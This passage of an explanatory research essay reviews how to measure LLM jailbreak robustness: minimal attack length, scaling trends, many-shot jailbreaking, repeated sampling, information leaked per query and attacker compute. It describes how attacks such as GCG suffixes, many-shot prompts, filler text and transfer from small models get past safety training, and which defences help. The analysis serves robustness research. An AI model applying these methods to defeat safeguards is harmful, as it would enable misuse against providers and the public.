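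This approach compares attacks on equal terms, but a perplexity limit also partly limits length. Suppose a request has 40 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and each added token of gibberish has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Three such tokens raise the perplexity of the whole prompt to 36, and twenty raise it to 342. A limit of 100 would allow at most nine tokens of gibberish, or eighteen if the request had 80 tokens. Scoring each short stretch of the prompt separately would reduce this effect.

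A researcher could compare two models by length by drawing two curves for each, one for any text and one for text below a fixed perplexity. A model might resist low-perplexity attacks well but do badly when any text is allowed, as the safety-trained Qwen3 perhaps would.

### Are larger models harder to break?

An early study from FAR.AI, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024), found that increasing model size alone did little or nothing to improve robustness, but that larger models responded substantially better to adversarial training.

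*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) is the fuller version and presents both findings more cautiously. Most of its experiments used models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and not spam, because success is then unambiguous. An attack succeeded if it flipped a correct answer. For film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time on a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time on one with 12 billion. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no difference.

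Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. Larger models needed fewer rounds of it to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each round uses more. Larger models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every size tested, though the advantage shrank as models grew.

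The researchers also trained Pythia models on adversarial suffixes and then tested them with the adversarial text in other positions. The larger models kept most of their protection when the text sat 90% of the way through the prompt, but no model of any size reliably did when the text came first.

None of these experiments measured length. GCG always used 10 tokens and BEAST 25, so each result gives at most one point on a length curve.

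Results for chat models are also mixed. Howe and colleagues found that among Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones resisted harmful requests better, which they attribute to safety training. For Llama 2, however, *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports GCG success rates of 46% at 7 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 52% at 70 billion.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the computation GCG needed to break half of the requests rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Most of that increase probably comes from running a larger model, since 14 times as many parameters means about 14 times as many operations per token. For the template attack, the computation rose only 2.8-fold. Length has an advantage over computation here, since the extra operations needed to run a larger model don't in themselves make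 the suffix longer.

### Frontier models

As of December 2026, no published comparison of frontier models by minimal length appears to exist. Evaluators compare them by effort instead, as Davies did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold from one model to another.

An outsider could hardly run even the single-token test on a closed model, because it would take tens of millions of harmful requests and the provider would probably block the account long before the test finished. The developer could run the test internally to get one exact point on the length curve to compare with the next model.

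## Does a longer minimal length make a model safer in practice?

A longer minimal length makes a model safer when something caps the amount of text an attacker can add. It does much less to stop the many attackers who run out of time, money or attempts long before they reach that cap.

### Where length limits an attacker

Some systems give outsiders only a small field to write in, such as the title of a calendar invitation that an AI agent will read. Suppose the field holds 50 tokens and the harmful request takes 15, leaving 35 for adversarial text. If the model's true length curve is at 10% for 35 tokens, an attacker can break at most 10% of requests through that field, whatever the search budget. The same reasoning applies to a filter that rejects long messages, provided the attacker can't split the text across several messages.

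A developer knows only the length of the shortest jailbreak found so far. If that is 40 tokens, capping inputs at 35 does not guarantee safety, because a shorter jailbreak may exist. Only a certified minimum length or an exhaustive search would justify the cap. The Semantic Representation Attack breaks some models with 2 or 3 tokens, and no useful input field would be short enough to prevent that.

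Minimal length also stays the same when a better attack appears, whereas a success rate changes, and minimal length can still distinguish between models that attacks break almost every time. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with fixed templates and had success rates of 99%, 98% and 94%, but breaking half of the requests took 2.8 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Minimal length might distinguish between these three models too, though nobody has tested this.

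### Long prompts can be cheap

The argument that a longer minimal length makes a model safer assumes that longer attacks take the attacker more effort. Many-shot jailbreaking is a clear counterexample. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and put the real request at the end. They didn't have to search for effective tokens, because a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse wrote the exchanges.

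On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the many-shot attack failed with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. For requests involving misuse, such as deception, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. A prompt of that length is thousands of times longer than a typical suffix, but it costs 21 cents at an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens. An attacker who can't see a model's weights may well prefer it to a long search for a 3-token suffix. Filters that reject high-perplexity text may also catch short gibberish, but they let ordinary-looking prose through.

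Many-shot prompts work through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Anil and colleagues measured how unlikely a particular harmful answer was after n shots, and fitted

−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K.

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets how hard the attack is at the start, α sets how quickly extra shots help, and K is a floor that the left side stays above no matter how many shots are used. The researchers found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 tended to need fewer shots, probably because larger models are better at learning from examples.

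Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged. If K is zero, the number of shots needed to reach a given probability is proportional to C^(1/α). For example, if α were 0.5, raising C by 50% would multiply the number of shots by 2.25. Training the model to refuse many-shot prompts of up to ten shots had the same kind of effect. Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) concludes that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

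A longer minimal length protects a model if the attack no longer fits in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Anthropic notes that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs. Attackers can also reduce the length they need by combining methods. When Anil and colleagues added an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeing phrase, the probability of a harmful answer rose at every prompt length.

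Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. With 205 shots, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests in the deception category. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this to 54%, while putting warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The researchers hadn't yet tested how much the warnings reduce the model's usefulness. Testing the model without its warnings would badly underestimate the complete system's robustness to this attack.

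### Is it the examples or the length?

Researchers have since disagreed about why long prompts succeed. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 harmful requests that the models had refused without an attack. They filled contexts of the same length with different numbers of examples and found that the success rate depended mainly on context length.

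The content of the examples hardly mattered. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Repeating one exchange hundreds of times also worked, as did filler text in the style of lorem ipsum, which is even easier to produce than a set of harmful exchanges.

But most of these prompts began with a malicious instruction. With an ordinary safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its maximum length. So the filler may only weaken a model when another jailbreak is already making it more likely to comply.

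The success rate also rose and fell as length increased, with an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens and a second rise near the maximum. A length curve would stay flat where the success rate fell.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, emphasize the examples more. They tracked how two models represented the same harmful request as they added harmful examples before it. With one example, the representation lay among those of other harmful requests. It moved steadily as they added more, and with 16 it lay among those of harmless requests. They argue that, to a first approximation, reading the examples has the same effect as briefly training the model on them. Their defence adds one harmful question and a refusal after the user's request, and they report that this substantially reduces the attack's success rate.

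This account doesn't explain why lorem ipsum would work, since training on meaningless text shouldn't teach a model to comply. Harmful examples and very long inputs may have separate effects. Neither kind of input resembles a short optimised suffix, so a model's minimal length may be a poor predictor of how well it resists either.

### Fewer tokens or more tries

An attacker can also make up for a weak short input by trying it many times. Suppose a 5-token addition works 1% of the time and a 40-token addition works 90% of the time. Trying the short one 300 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success, and trying the long one twice gives a 99% chance. If the request takes 15 tokens and each answer 300, the short addition uses 96,000 tokens and the long one 710. An account that sends the same harmful request 300 times is also much easier to notice.

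A filter on the answers can make attacks harder without changing the model. If it independently catches 95% of harmful answers, the 40-token addition succeeds on 4.5% of tries, and the attacker needs 66 tries for a 95% chance of success.

Halder and colleagues studied how quickly extra tries pay off. Let P be the probability that the model answers a given request safely on one try. The probability of k safe answers in a row is P^k, and averaging this over all requests gives the share that still resists. For large k, they show that this share is roughly

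C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

Here μ = −ln P_max, where P_max is the highest value that P approaches for any request. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, P_max is 1 and μ is 0, so the formula reduces to a power of k. If every request has a real chance of failing on each try, μ is positive and the exponential dominates. The exponent ν depends on how many requests have P close to P_max.

With μ = 0 and ν = 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share that resists. Halder and colleagues found that P_max was about 0.9 for Llama 3.2 3B under a GCG attack, and at that value seven more tries are enough to halve it.

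Researchers sampled up to 128 answers per request from models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With nothing added to the requests, the share that the models resisted fell slowly as the number of answers k grew, roughly as a power of k. It fell exponentially when the researchers added either a GCG string shared by all requests or text that AutoDAN had written for each one. For an OpenAI model that they considered stronger, the decline followed a power law even under attack.

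Their explanation comes from the physics of magnets. It treats each token as a tiny magnet that points up or down, and adversarial text as an outside magnetic field that pulls the tokens towards an unsafe answer. They identify the strength of the field with the length of the jailbreak prompt, so a short prompt (a weak field) gives the power law and a long one (a strong field) gives the exponential.

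That last step is an interpretation of the model, because the experiments didn't vary length alone. The GCG string began as 20 tokens and AutoDAN produces prose, so the two attacks differ in much more than length.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli interprets the exponential differently. Suppose a test set has three requests, which an attack breaks on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tries. After 1,000 tries, the first two have almost certainly broken, while the third still has a 37% chance of holding. Every further 1,000 tries multiply the share that resists by about 0.37. This decay is exponential, but it reflects only the hardest request. A longer list would probably include a harder one, so the exponential would start later.

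Biroli tested the supposed power law with 400 AdvBench requests and 10,000 random variations of each. The exponent, which should be constant, increased from 0.1 at two variations to more than 2 at several hundred, then rose sharply once the hardest request dominated. In random subsets of the requests, the sharp rise took more variations to appear when the subset was larger, as expected if the size of the test set causes it. The main judge was poor, since people agreed with only 14% of its flags on one model, but the exponent also drifted with a stricter judge.

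The two studies used different attacks, so Biroli's result doesn't directly refute the other one. Most of Biroli's variations added random noise to the vectors that represent the request, and the paper says that its model doesn't cover searches such as GCG or AutoDAN. But Halder and colleagues also used finite lists, of 520 and 200 requests. Stronger adversarial text might make even the hardest request on the list breakable within 128 tries. Their curves would then become exponential without any change in the underlying law, and a developer who relied on them would underestimate how many requests outside the list still resist attack.

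### What each query reveals

The number of tries also depends on what the attacker learns from each one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat an attack as an attempt to infer an unknown property T, such as whether the model will comply, from what the provider lets the attacker see, Z. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits that one reply carries about T. To bring the chance of failure down to ε, they argue, an attacker needs at least

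N = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. For ε = 5%, a leak of 0.01 bits per query gives 432 queries and a leak of 0.1 bits gives 43.

The formula can't give the exact minimum number of queries. A reply that settled the question with certainty would carry at most one bit, and one query would be enough, but the formula would still give more than four. It is safer to use it only as a proportion, where halving the information leaked per reply doubles the number of queries.

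The experiments support that rule for attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Kaneko and Baldwin ran GCG and PAIR against seven models in three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. When they plotted the number of queries against the leak on logarithmic scales, the slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of instructions didn't follow the rule and needed far more queries.

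An attacker who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Also showing the answer's token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't change which inputs jailbreak it, so the minimal length stays the same, but finding one can take more than ten times as many queries. This is a strong argument against relying on minimal length alone, since a developer who tracked only length would see no benefit from hiding the reasoning.

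### Counting the attacker's computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2 · N · L operations to process L tokens, so longer prompts take more computation. By this estimate, one 70,000-token prompt takes about 980 trillion operations on a 7-billion-parameter model. Their GCG attack on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 had used an average of about 400 trillion operations per request by the time it succeeded on half of the requests. Many-shot prompts are therefore easy to write and cheap to buy, but they take a lot of computation.

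Counting operations can reveal differences that length hides. Tulu 3 is a family of open models released with a copy from each stage of training, and Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four 8-billion-parameter copies. The table shows the computation each attack needed to break half of the HarmBench requests, in trillions of operations per request:

| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Fixed templates |
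|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| After training on people's preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 504 | 72 | 26 |

GCG started from a 20-token suffix at every stage. A table of found lengths would therefore show 20 tokens for both the base model and the preference-trained model, although the preference-trained model took almost nine times as much computation to break. The model was hardest to attack after the second stage, and later training made it easier to attack. "Not reached" means only that the attack didn't break half of the requests within ten steps.

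These figures still depend on how the attacker searches. The researchers also optimised GCG suffixes on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is 16 times as large. The suffixes worked for 15% of the requests, and the search took a fraction of the compute it would have taken on the larger model. For those requests, attacking the larger model directly overestimates the work factor.
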